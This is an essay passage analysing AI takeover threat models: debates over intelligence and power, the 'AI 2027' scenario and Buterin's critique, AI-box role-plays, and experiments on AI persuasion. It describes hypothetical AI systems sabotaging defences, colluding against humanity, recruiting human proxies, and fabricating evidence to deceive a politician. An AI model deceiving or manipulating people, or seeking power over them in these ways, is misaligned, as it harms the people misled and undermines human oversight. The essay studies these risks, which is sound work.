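Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the criticism in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, because capabilities can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that such obstacles give no reason to expect that AI will happen to stop close to the human range. Their argument supports expecting very capable AI, but it doesn't establish how much power that AI would have.

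Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, considers how intelligence relates to power under two definitions of intelligence. If it means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Patel argues, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means something more like skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, since physicists, for example, don't run the world. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning, whereas real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

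Patel adds that intelligence seems to do more for societies than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, rather than one AI to out-think the world. A commenter replied that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's, which people rarely have together. The British example supports the commenter at least as much as Patel, because if intelligence brings power to whole societies, it should also bring power to a large and united population of AI systems.

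### Grace's other doubts about overpowering humanity

One part of Grace's essay grants that AI systems might have dangerous goals and asks whether they could then overpower humanity. Grace mainly disputes the idea that an AI somewhat more capable than the best human would soon have technology somewhat better than humanity's. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. An AI slightly better than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to match that work in private. This argument may not hold where progress depends on a few exceptional minds. For example, if an AI solves a mathematical problem that no human can, it has outdone humanity as well as the best mathematician.

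What an AI gains from its work will also depend on what people allow it to have. A person's influence varies greatly with whether they have a job and whether they can own property or hold office. If the income from an AI's work goes to its owners, the AI could do a large share of the world's research without accumulating anything of its own.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace thinks the relevant opponents are people with the latest tools, and asks what advantages an AI that acts on its own would still have over them. There may be abilities that developers can't build into a tool. An AI agent would also take the final goal into account at every step, and would use its abilities more smoothly than a person uses software. Smoothness matters most for quick tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic has an advantage when buying groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to get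 out a calculator. Grace thinks the same may be true of advanced science, so AI agents might have a large lead in fast-moving situations but only a small one in slow, important projects. People may also prefer a slower human to a faster AI whose motives they can't check.

Another question is how much headroom tasks have, meaning how far performance can improve beyond the human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, since people can already play perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because small measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. Grace guesses that most tasks have a lot of headroom but considers the question open.

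Grace also doubts that intelligence usually outweighs other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace rejects the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to be informative, citing a gap of about 2,000 Elo points between the best and worst chess players, compared with perhaps 400 to 2,800 between amateur play and random moves.

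The income figures are still weak evidence about AI, because they compare people who live under the same laws and can't copy themselves, and they provide little information about abilities outside the human range. Grace thinks humans became powerful by building on one another's discoveries, which the elephants have no way of doing.

Grace makes a stronger argument by asking how much thinking the AI systems would do in total, and how much of it they would direct at gaining power. They probably couldn't take over if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, and probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations, but most of the plausible cases lie in between. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

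### A lead over whom?

Whether an AI could overpower humans depends on how much more capable it is than its opponents and the AI systems they use, so being more intelligent than any human may not be enough. An AI that could overpower the world of 2020 might fail in a world where governments, companies and armies already had systems almost as good. If near-human AI exists for several years before anything far more capable, people can use it to find software flaws, monitor other AI systems and develop medical defences. They will also have had time to see how such systems misbehave.

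Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the few survivors. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's abilities, including their ability to defend themselves, stay roughly where they are. In the scenario, cancer and ageing are also cured by 2029, and Buterin argues that a civilisation that could do that should be much harder to kill with a disease.

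Buterin supports this with a rough calculation. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, tests that immediately told people when to isolate by a factor of three, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18, which Buterin says would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. However, the estimate is for existing diseases, and an AI designing a new one could try to get around these measures. Buterin replies that the defenders would have AI too, and that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with lamps, filters and sensors.

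These defences work only if the AI doesn't control all the local police and security forces, can't hack every defence at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences. Buterin concedes that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he doesn't promise that humans would win. But an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of even partial failure.

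Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare defences against any particular attack, but in this ending nobody has such a system. Humans never learn how to make AI systems loyal, and the most capable systems, all of them hostile, supply the new technology, so they could neglect or sabotage the defences that would stop them. Kokotajlo thinks that a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, but that there would be more hope if several companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy system. Kokotajlo accepts that the real event would probably be messier than the scenario, but expects the AI to be "the superior player" and to be in a stronger position as well.

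In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski made a version of the chess argument, that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any humans could think of and block. Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag might not matter much if both the takeover and the defences required years of construction. He also pointed out that an AI that held back good defensive ideas would risk discovery, since its developers could compare its ideas with those of human experts. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicious employees could convince enough of their colleagues that something was wrong.

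They also disagreed about what several hostile AI systems would do. Lukas Finnveden expected them to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggested that one system might do better by siding with humans in return for most of the universe's resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans would have no way of enforcing such a deal.

Buterin's objection succeeds against any argument that assumes, without giving a reason, that the defenders' abilities stay the same. "AI 2027" does give a reason, which is that the defenders' best AI systems are on the attacker's side. Its claim that the strongest AI would be capable enough to win therefore depends partly on a claim about what AI systems would be inclined to do. Someone who expects even one of the leading systems to be trustworthy has much less reason to accept it.

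### Whether the case needs a sudden jump

A sudden jump in capability would give the defenders no time to catch up. In *More Was Possible*, her Asterisk magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier argues that their case depends on such a jump. By her count, the book's introduction has two sentences on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and the book never defends it. Progress in neural networks has so far been continuous, and Collier argues that if it stays that way, people will have more than one chance to get the design of a powerful AI right.

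*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the book's story was deliberately written without an early intelligence explosion, and that Sable can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. It also says that humanity has one chance because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible, as with an asteroid that people had only one opportunity to deflect. Earlier space missions would provide useful experience, but not a second attempt. Weaker AI systems also might not be a reliable guide to stronger ones, since an AI with no hope of taking over gains nothing by plotting to do so.

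In response, Collier withdrew the claim about an intelligence explosion as too extreme, but maintained that the story requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

The reply is right that nobody gets a second try after permanently losing control. But the chance of failing on the first try depends on what people have learned from earlier systems and what defences they have built using those systems. Gradual progress lets people learn more and build more defences.

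Gradual progress doesn't guarantee a small gap between the leader and the defenders, however, because progress can be both smooth and fast. Suppose ability could be measured by a single number that doubles every *T* months, and the defenders are *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*). With a six-month lag, that factor is about 1.4 if ability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month, though growth is smooth in both cases. No such measure of ability exists, and nobody knows what factor would be enough for a takeover, but the calculation shows why Kokotajlo worries about a lag that might seem harmless at today's pace.

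A takeover argument therefore does not need a sudden jump in capability if it gives another reason why the defenders would be outmatched. Progress might be very fast, or the defenders' own AI systems might refuse to help them. If progress is slow and those systems are reliable, it is much harder to see how a decisive gap would arise.

### Whether AI systems with power would disempower humans

Bales asks whether humans would lose their power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. In one sense, they fairly clearly would. Some philosophers would say that AI systems already dominated humanity if they could control people at will, without regard to anyone's interests, even if they never used that ability. It is less certain whether the systems would use it.

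AI systems might control people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Either motive would lead to control only at an intermediate level of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker systems couldn't control people, and far stronger ones would have neither motive. If AI improves steadily, it should pass through this zone. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need human labour or be threatened by interference. A system might also disempower people only until it became so capable that it no longer had either motive.

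Even if an AI could overpower people, force might not be its best method. Countries can benefit from one another's labour through trade as well as conquest, and war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from any AI systems still on their side, so it might prefer to pay them for their work. Trade could still leave people subordinate. Critics accuse powerful states of using trade and lending to control weaker ones, and AI systems might do the same to people. Anyone who expects this has to explain how the economic relationship would go wrong, which is a different argument from one about conquest.

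Systems beyond the Goldilocks zone could still harm people by taking resources that people need. How much a system took would depend on its goals. A trading system whose only goal was to give good advice about one stock within the next minute would need very little. One whose goal was to make as much money as possible, for as long as possible and by any means, might never have enough resources.

Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the second kind. If they do and are far more capable than humans, the case for expecting radical human disempowerment is relatively strong. If their goals are modest, even very powerful systems might have little reason to take over civilisation. If people had weapons that could survive a first strike, a purely self-interested AI might find it safer to leave them the Earth and look for resources elsewhere in the galaxy.

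## What superhuman persuasion means and why some expect it

An AI that begins without weapons, factories or property would have to get them from people, so in nearly every takeover scenario it has some power to persuade. Authors often call this "superhuman persuasion", a phrase used for claims of very different strength.

### Three grades of persuasion

In the weakest sense, superhuman persuasion means that an AI persuades better than ordinary people do. In a stronger sense, it means that the AI persuades better than experts such as champion debaters or professional fundraisers. In the strongest sense, it means that the AI can get almost anyone to do almost anything, even someone who expects the attempt and has decided to refuse.

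Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems have already reached the first two grades in text conversations. This is only weak evidence about the third grade, because only the first two are comparisons with people. If the best human persuader could get 5% of strangers to do a large favour, an AI that could get 10% to do it would be twice as good but would still fail with 90% of them.

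Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay, describes a level between the second and third grades. A person is warned that an AI may be lying and can fake realistic videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI reaches this level if there is about a 50% chance that, for the next few days, the person trusts it more than other sources of information. Barnes argues that a few days may be enough if the person comes back to the AI before the effect wears off.

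Takeover scenarios need different grades:

| What the AI does | What makes it easier or harder | Grade it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hires unwitting helpers | It can pay them, and can try someone else if they refuse | First, or less if the pay is good |
| Wins a mass following | It needs only some of the public, but rival leaders compete for them | Second |
| Captures one key decision-maker | It can't choose an easier target, and the person has other advisers | Second if the person already relies on it, otherwise closer to the third |
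| Talks a determined opponent round | The person expects manipulation and can simply refuse | Third |

How persuasive an AI would need to be depends partly on whether it needs particular people or can use anyone who agrees to help. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do what it asked. If it approached 100 million people, it would gain 10,000 helpers. If it needed one particular general, and generals were no more suggestible than anyone else, its chance would be one in 10,000. Approaching so many people would also be risky. If one in 1,000 reported the request, the authorities would receive ten reports for every helper the AI gained. The AI could reduce this risk by offering jobs that look ordinary, as Sable does with many of its recruits in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

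### The AI-box role-plays

The best-known evidence for the third grade comes from a series of games. People had often suggested that developers could keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade someone to let it out. In 2002 he offered to demonstrate this by playing the AI.

Yudkowsky published rules for the game. The AI player and a "gatekeeper" talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or saying no. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI, so tricking them into typing the right words doesn't count. The AI player may lie but can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI player also decides the results of any tests the gatekeeper carries out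 in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to supply one, and both players must treat it as real. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules after the second game, but reports having followed the AI player's rules in both.

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002 and stood to receive $10 if he kept the AI in. David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July and stood to receive $20. Both men let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

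Other AI players have mostly lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, but says that gatekeepers should win by default and calls the exceptions "a statistical anomaly". The gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out later no longer stood by the decision, and described going through a "let the AI out of the box phase". A real AI would need to get out only once, so persuading a gatekeeper temporarily would be enough.

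The players have kept nearly all the conversations secret. Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." This is a fair point, because an AI player would have tried something different on a different gatekeeper. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have heard a very strong argument, or been tired, sympathetic, or aware that releasing a pretend AI would hurt nobody. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

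The games are good evidence against the claim that no words could persuade a determined gatekeeper. They don't show that anyone is nearly irresistible, since Yudkowsky lost two of the five games, but a superintelligence might do much better. Under the rules, one gatekeeper made the decision alone and could not consult friends, whereas a real laboratory could require several people to agree. If three gatekeepers each had an independent three-in-five chance of giving in, all three would do so only about 22% of the time. In practice they would influence one another, which could help or hinder the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee but did not run it.

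### Reasons to expect it

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast. In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have "some very strange outcomes". He didn't give a reason in the post or say which grade of persuasion he meant. The forecast has come true for text conversations if he meant the first or second grade, but it hasn't yet come true if he meant the third.

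One reason to expect persuasion to improve early is that an AI can practise it cheaply. A developer can pay someone to talk to the AI for ten minutes, ask what they now think, and use the answer to train it. Barnes calculates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million such conversations. A person who had twenty a day would need about 4,000 years to have that many.

There is also plenty of money for persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where advertisers can quickly see what works. A developer might also create a persuasive AI by accident. Barnes points out that a chatbot trained on customers' ratings will tend to learn to tell people what they want to hear.

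This kind of practice is limited because people may not believe a month later what they say after ten minutes, or act on it. Follow-up surveys would help. But nobody can run millions of trials of the requests that would matter most in a takeover, such as asking a president to hand over command of the armed forces. The AI would have to get good at those by practising on smaller requests. Barnes estimated a 15% chance that the level of persuasion described above would become possible at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans, but called this and similar estimates "very made-up numbers".

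Another reason is that chatbots have already had drastic effects on some people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how an AI might gain political power, cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which people who talk to a chatbot at length become delusional. Some have ruined their lives and gained only the belief that they were historically important. Barnes describes users of Replika, a companion app, who urged other users to close the app when they weren't using it, because their own companion had said it suffered when left alone.

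In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman called chatbot psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" and spoke of "a few basis points" (hundredths of one per cent) of people who were close to losing touch with reality. He also said that a tenth of the world used ChatGPT each week. That is about 800 million people, and one basis point of them is 80,000. An AI that could choose whom to persuade might not need more followers than that.

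But these cases don't show that an AI can steer people towards its own goal. The people affected mostly harmed themselves, and the essay concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. Barnes thinks it is much harder to give someone a particular false belief than to produce one of the delusions that brain damage can cause, though beliefs about whom to trust may be among the easier ones to instil. The most vulnerable people may also not be the most useful to an AI. One commenter on the essay observed that young engineers and security experts, whom an AI would especially want, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots.

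Altman worries more about a takeover that no AI intends. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince everyone of something without having any aim. Tyler Cowen, the economist interviewing him, replied that professors find people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario requires enormous reach rather than great skill, but it involves people gradually losing control rather than an AI seizing it.

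### How an AI would learn to inspire loyalty

Fodor asked how an AI would learn to manipulate large groups, pointing out that people develop social skills through years of contact with others and that many intelligent people never become good at them. Fodor also thought the task was poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. This part of the objection is now weaker, because developers train language models on an enormous record of how people talk to one another and then on people's reactions to the models' answers. The resulting systems can out-argue experts.

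Fodor also asked how an AI would inspire the kind of loyalty that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler did. Those leaders relied on personal presence, oratory and their own accomplishments, whereas an AI would have only text or video. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. It could also use bribes and threats, but successful leaders haven't won obedience mainly that way, and governments can freeze an AI's money.

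Defenders of the premise reply that people have often ruled from behind the throne through loyal officials, though these officials sometimes rebelled. An AI can also speak, show a face and give each follower as much attention as they want, which no general could do for a whole army. The devotion of some chatbot users shows that text alone can create a strong attachment. It is much less clear whether such people would risk prison or death for an AI in an organised way, which is the kind of loyalty Fodor was asking about.

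### Whether people are too hard to persuade

Evolution may have left little room for improvement in persuasion. Our ancestors gained a great deal from influencing others and from not being fooled, so Barnes expects there to be few easy ways of manipulating people. The CIA looked for such methods in MKUltra, its secret research programme on mind control, and had little success, although Barnes's impression is that the programme wasn't especially well run. Our ancestors had little need of mathematics, so a commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expected AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpassed them at persuasion.

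The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a more detailed version of the argument in the book *Not Born Yesterday* and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Mercier argues that communication survives only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who were easy to exploit would evolve to stop listening. Humans take in far more information from others than chimpanzees do, and Mercier thinks this was possible only because humans also became good at checking what they hear. Mercier calls this combination "open vigilance". On this account, mass persuasion by politicians, preachers and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much.

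An obvious objection is that people evolved to judge other people in small groups, not machines with access to millions of conversations. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, compared this to diet, where people rely on instincts that once led them to healthy food but now face flavoured crisps that thousands of food scientists helped to design. Mercier answered that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only around 10%, and that people who feel overwhelmed by information usually err by rejecting true claims. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than many think, but is much less convinced that their vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful.

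Mercier's account also allows for a persuasive AI. In laboratory studies, people readily changed their minds when someone gave them a good enough argument, even about puzzles they were sure they had solved. An AI that usually had good arguments would persuade vigilant people because its arguments would meet their standards.

A related objection is that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, or little of what Grace calls headroom. Unlike a game of chess, a conversation depends on the other person's mood, history and friends, most of which the persuader can't see. Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly under different conditions, which suggests that successful politicians owe much to fortunate circumstances. Salespeople, too, may succeed largely by finding suitable customers and making many attempts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that influential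 theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on persuasion.

How much a low ceiling on persuasion would protect humanity depends on the AI's plan. Suppose a skilled person has a 10% chance of getting a stranger to make a large sacrifice, the best possible persuader has a 20% chance, and each stranger decides independently. If an AI that persuades as well as possible needs five particular people to agree, its chance of persuading them all is about 0.03%. If it needs any one of ten people, its chance is about 89%, compared with 65% for the skilled person. The objection is therefore strong against scenarios in which the AI must win over several specific officials, but weak if it only needs some helpers.

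Persuasion may also have a higher ceiling with individuals than with crowds. A politician has to give everyone the same speech, while an AI could talk to each voter privately about what that voter cares about. Barnes thinks a shortage of time for personal conversation is the main limit on persuasion now, and that AI's influence may come to resemble that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. This advantage comes from numbers, as in Karnofsky's argument, and wouldn't require any single conversation to be better than one a person could manage.

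People may also adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they might become more stubborn and sceptical once they know that AI can argue well for anything. That would protect them somewhat, but they would also reject good advice. And they can adapt only to tactics they notice, so experience with pushy chatbots might not prepare them for manipulation by one that had always been honest with them before.

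### The efficient market for power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* records a debate between its author and a friend who believed that the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient financial market, traders have already taken any easy profits. The friend thought the same was true of influence, because many ambitious people are already looking for ways to gain power, and rivals and institutions respond when someone finds one. The friend also thought a society is harder to take over suddenly than a computer, because people notice that something strange is happening and resist.

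The essayist replied that dictators have overcome this resistance, so a superintelligence could too. It could find a human proxy, or preferably many, and help them take over a country. Twentieth-century dictators were able to order the building of whatever their armies needed, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. An AI with a proxy in such a position could have people build the machines that would eventually let it do without people. (The essayist doesn't expect events to go this way, because an AI would probably have faster methods.)

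The essay accepts that luck helped dictators and that most people who want to be dictators fail, but denies that luck explains everything. Hitler and Lenin were unusually open about wanting power and wrote about their plans years in advance. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. AI might even cause the crisis, for instance through mass unemployment. An AI could also back many proxies and give more help to those who made progress.

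Looking only at dictators makes success seem more achievable than it is, because it leaves out the people who tried and failed. Suppose 1% of people have an intense and deliberate desire for power, which raises their chance of becoming dictators from one in 100 million to one in a million. About half of all dictators would then have the trait, but 999,999 out of every million people with the trait would still fail. The essayist is right that dictators' shared traits are evidence against pure luck, but these traits don't show that anyone can gain power reliably.

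Backing many proxies is a better answer, but it depends heavily on how much the AI can improve each one's chances. If each of 100 proxies has an independent one-in-10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If the AI's help raises each chance to one in 100, the probability is about 63%. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because proxies in the same country would compete for the same position, and one who confessed could expose the AI and all the others. Lenin also didn't face opponents with AI systems of their own. Unless it had copies elsewhere, an AI might also be unable to wait as long as Lenin did, because its developers could replace it with a newer model.

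It also isn't clear that dictators owed their power mainly to persuasion. According to UnHerd, Mercier found that Hitler's speeches and Nazi propaganda did not persuade most people. This makes Hitler a poor example of mass persuasion, but if a leader can rule a country without convincing most of its people, an AI's proxy may not have to convince them either. The proxy would need a committed minority and some way of coercing the rest.

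The essay also proposes a much smaller target, the head of an AI company. Such people tend to be optimistic about AI and are likely to think well of a system they helped create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people, so an AI that controlled one company could spread spyware and look for more followers. The AI would have to win over only one person instead of a country, but it couldn't switch to someone easier to persuade, and the company's employees, directors and government might notice.

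A commenter asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Another replied that it would convince everyone it was safe, encourage them to build robots that could replace humans, and then take over. Under that plan, the AI needs robots as well as persuasion, and it has to keep people convinced until the robots are ready.

### Trust earned through useful work

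*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, argues that people will trust a powerful AI because it is usually right and trusting it is in their interest. The danger, on this view, is that they won't notice the few times it misleads them. Most arguments about superhuman persuasion instead imagine an AI trying to talk people into something, which the essay considers the wrong picture.

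In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI has long given a busy politician excellent advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. Over the next month, evidence accumulates: the chief of staff mentions that the adviser is often absent, a think tank report finds that the adviser's past suggestions were bad, and constituents write to demand the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When the politician asks for the case for the adviser, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

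Barnes had described a milder version, in which an assistant is reliably right about things its user can check, so the user comes to rely on it for things they can't. Barnes gave this a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and gave the more demanding level of persuasion half that chance.

This route requires less persuasive skill than the AI-box game because the politician isn't a determined opponent and dismissing an adviser is an ordinary decision. The essay doesn't claim that an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. Open vigilance might not offer much protection, because giving more weight to a source with a good record is normally sensible.

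One objection is that other people or other AI systems would expose the lie. The essay replies that the AI may control which messages the politician sees, and that people often keep false beliefs despite efforts to correct them. A second AI would help only if it were willing and able to reveal the deception. Politicians could protect themselves by trusting their AI less, but they might then lose to rivals who trusted theirs more.

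These replies rest on pessimistic assumptions, stated openly in the essay, that the AI is trying to deceive people, that different AI systems may cooperate in doing so, and that nobody has taken precautions. Human experts also have biases and interests, and governments have survived relying on them, partly because officials can compare several advisers and judge their reasons. An AI that summarised every document and briefed every adviser would make such comparisons much less useful. Governments could keep these comparisons useful by using AI systems from different developers and not letting copies of one system share a memory across departments.

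If influence comes mainly from earned trust, an AI's general competence matters more than its rhetoric, and a test of how well it argues with strangers could miss most of the danger. To gain influence this way, the AI would have to be patient enough to stay honest for months or years, and people would have to depend on it so heavily that they stopped checking what it told them.

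## What experiments on AI persuasion have found

Researchers have mostly studied how well AI argues with strangers, which is the easiest kind of persuasion to measure. They can randomly assign thousands of people to discuss an issue with a chatbot or to talk about something else, then compare how much each group's opinions change. By 2026 AI was more persuasive than world-class debaters in such experiments, but it had far less influence when people used a chatbot for their own purposes.

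### Model size and campaign advertisements

In a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, more than 76,000 people discussed over 700 political issues with 19 models of very different sizes (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*). According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the number of facts a model put into its answers mattered more than its size or its use of personal information. This suggests that persuasiveness does not come automatically with general ability, so evidence that developers will build a bigger model is not, by itself, evidence that the model will be far more persuasive.

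*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. However, advertisements are a weak comparison because they can't answer questions or respond to objections.

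### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues chose much stronger opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. A computer matched each participant with either a human or an AI, and the participant didn't know which. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, usually for about 14 minutes.

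Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group (an "active control") talked to an AI about a neutral topic instead. Comparing the other groups with it removes any effect of simply chatting with an AI or answering the same questions twice. An effect of 10 percentage points means that people ended up, on average, 10 points further along the scale than the control group, not that 10% of them changed sides.

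The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. The experts could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

| Human opponents | How they prepared | AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
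|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | Chose their issues, researched them and practised for about an hour and a half | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Practised against the AI, reviewed their own results and saw what the AI would have said | About 4 points |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week in advance | About 6 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people by about 14 points on average, while the best of the 275 human persuaders, a coached debater, moved them by about 10. The AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the policy, although they had more room to move. Its advantage therefore didn't come mainly from encouraging people who already agreed.

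### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

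This is a problem for Mercier's view that people are good at checking what others tell them. Participants may have judged the arguments carefully, but they couldn't verify dozens of claims in 15 minutes. They might do better with more time, or if someone arguing the other side corrected the AI.

It is less certain that the facts themselves persuaded people. The 89% figure is a correlation between group averages, and the limits changed the AI's speed, the length of its messages and the number of claims at the same time. The rules also slowed the humans down, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaign office with ready-made answers might have done better.

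With the limits in place, the AI argued about as well as a coached elite debater. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that it had found arguments or psychological tricks that humans could not. They fit Karnofsky's argument from numbers better than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from superior thinking. Outside the experiments, an AI has no need to slow down when it persuades in text, but it might have to in a spoken conversation, since a listener can only take in so many words a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how well it would perform in speech.

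### How long the effect lasted

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, typically five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Because some of the AI's effect lasted for months, participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

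This fading would matter little if an AI had to persuade someone only once, as in the AI-box games. An AI that needed a loyal following would have to keep talking to its followers, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations rather than survey opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 7 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 points, more than three times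 as much. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus in the follow-up survey, they could no longer detect an effect.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

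The AI's success at changing opinions was a poor guide to its success at collecting signatures. The researchers gave the AI eight different strategies in the second experiment. Supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Changes of opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The AI was largely getting people to act on views they already held. (The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they were comparing only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one.)

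An AI looking for human helpers would therefore do best to start with people who already sympathised with the cause it claimed to serve. For the same reason, a test of debating skill could be a misleading measure of how well an AI would recruit.

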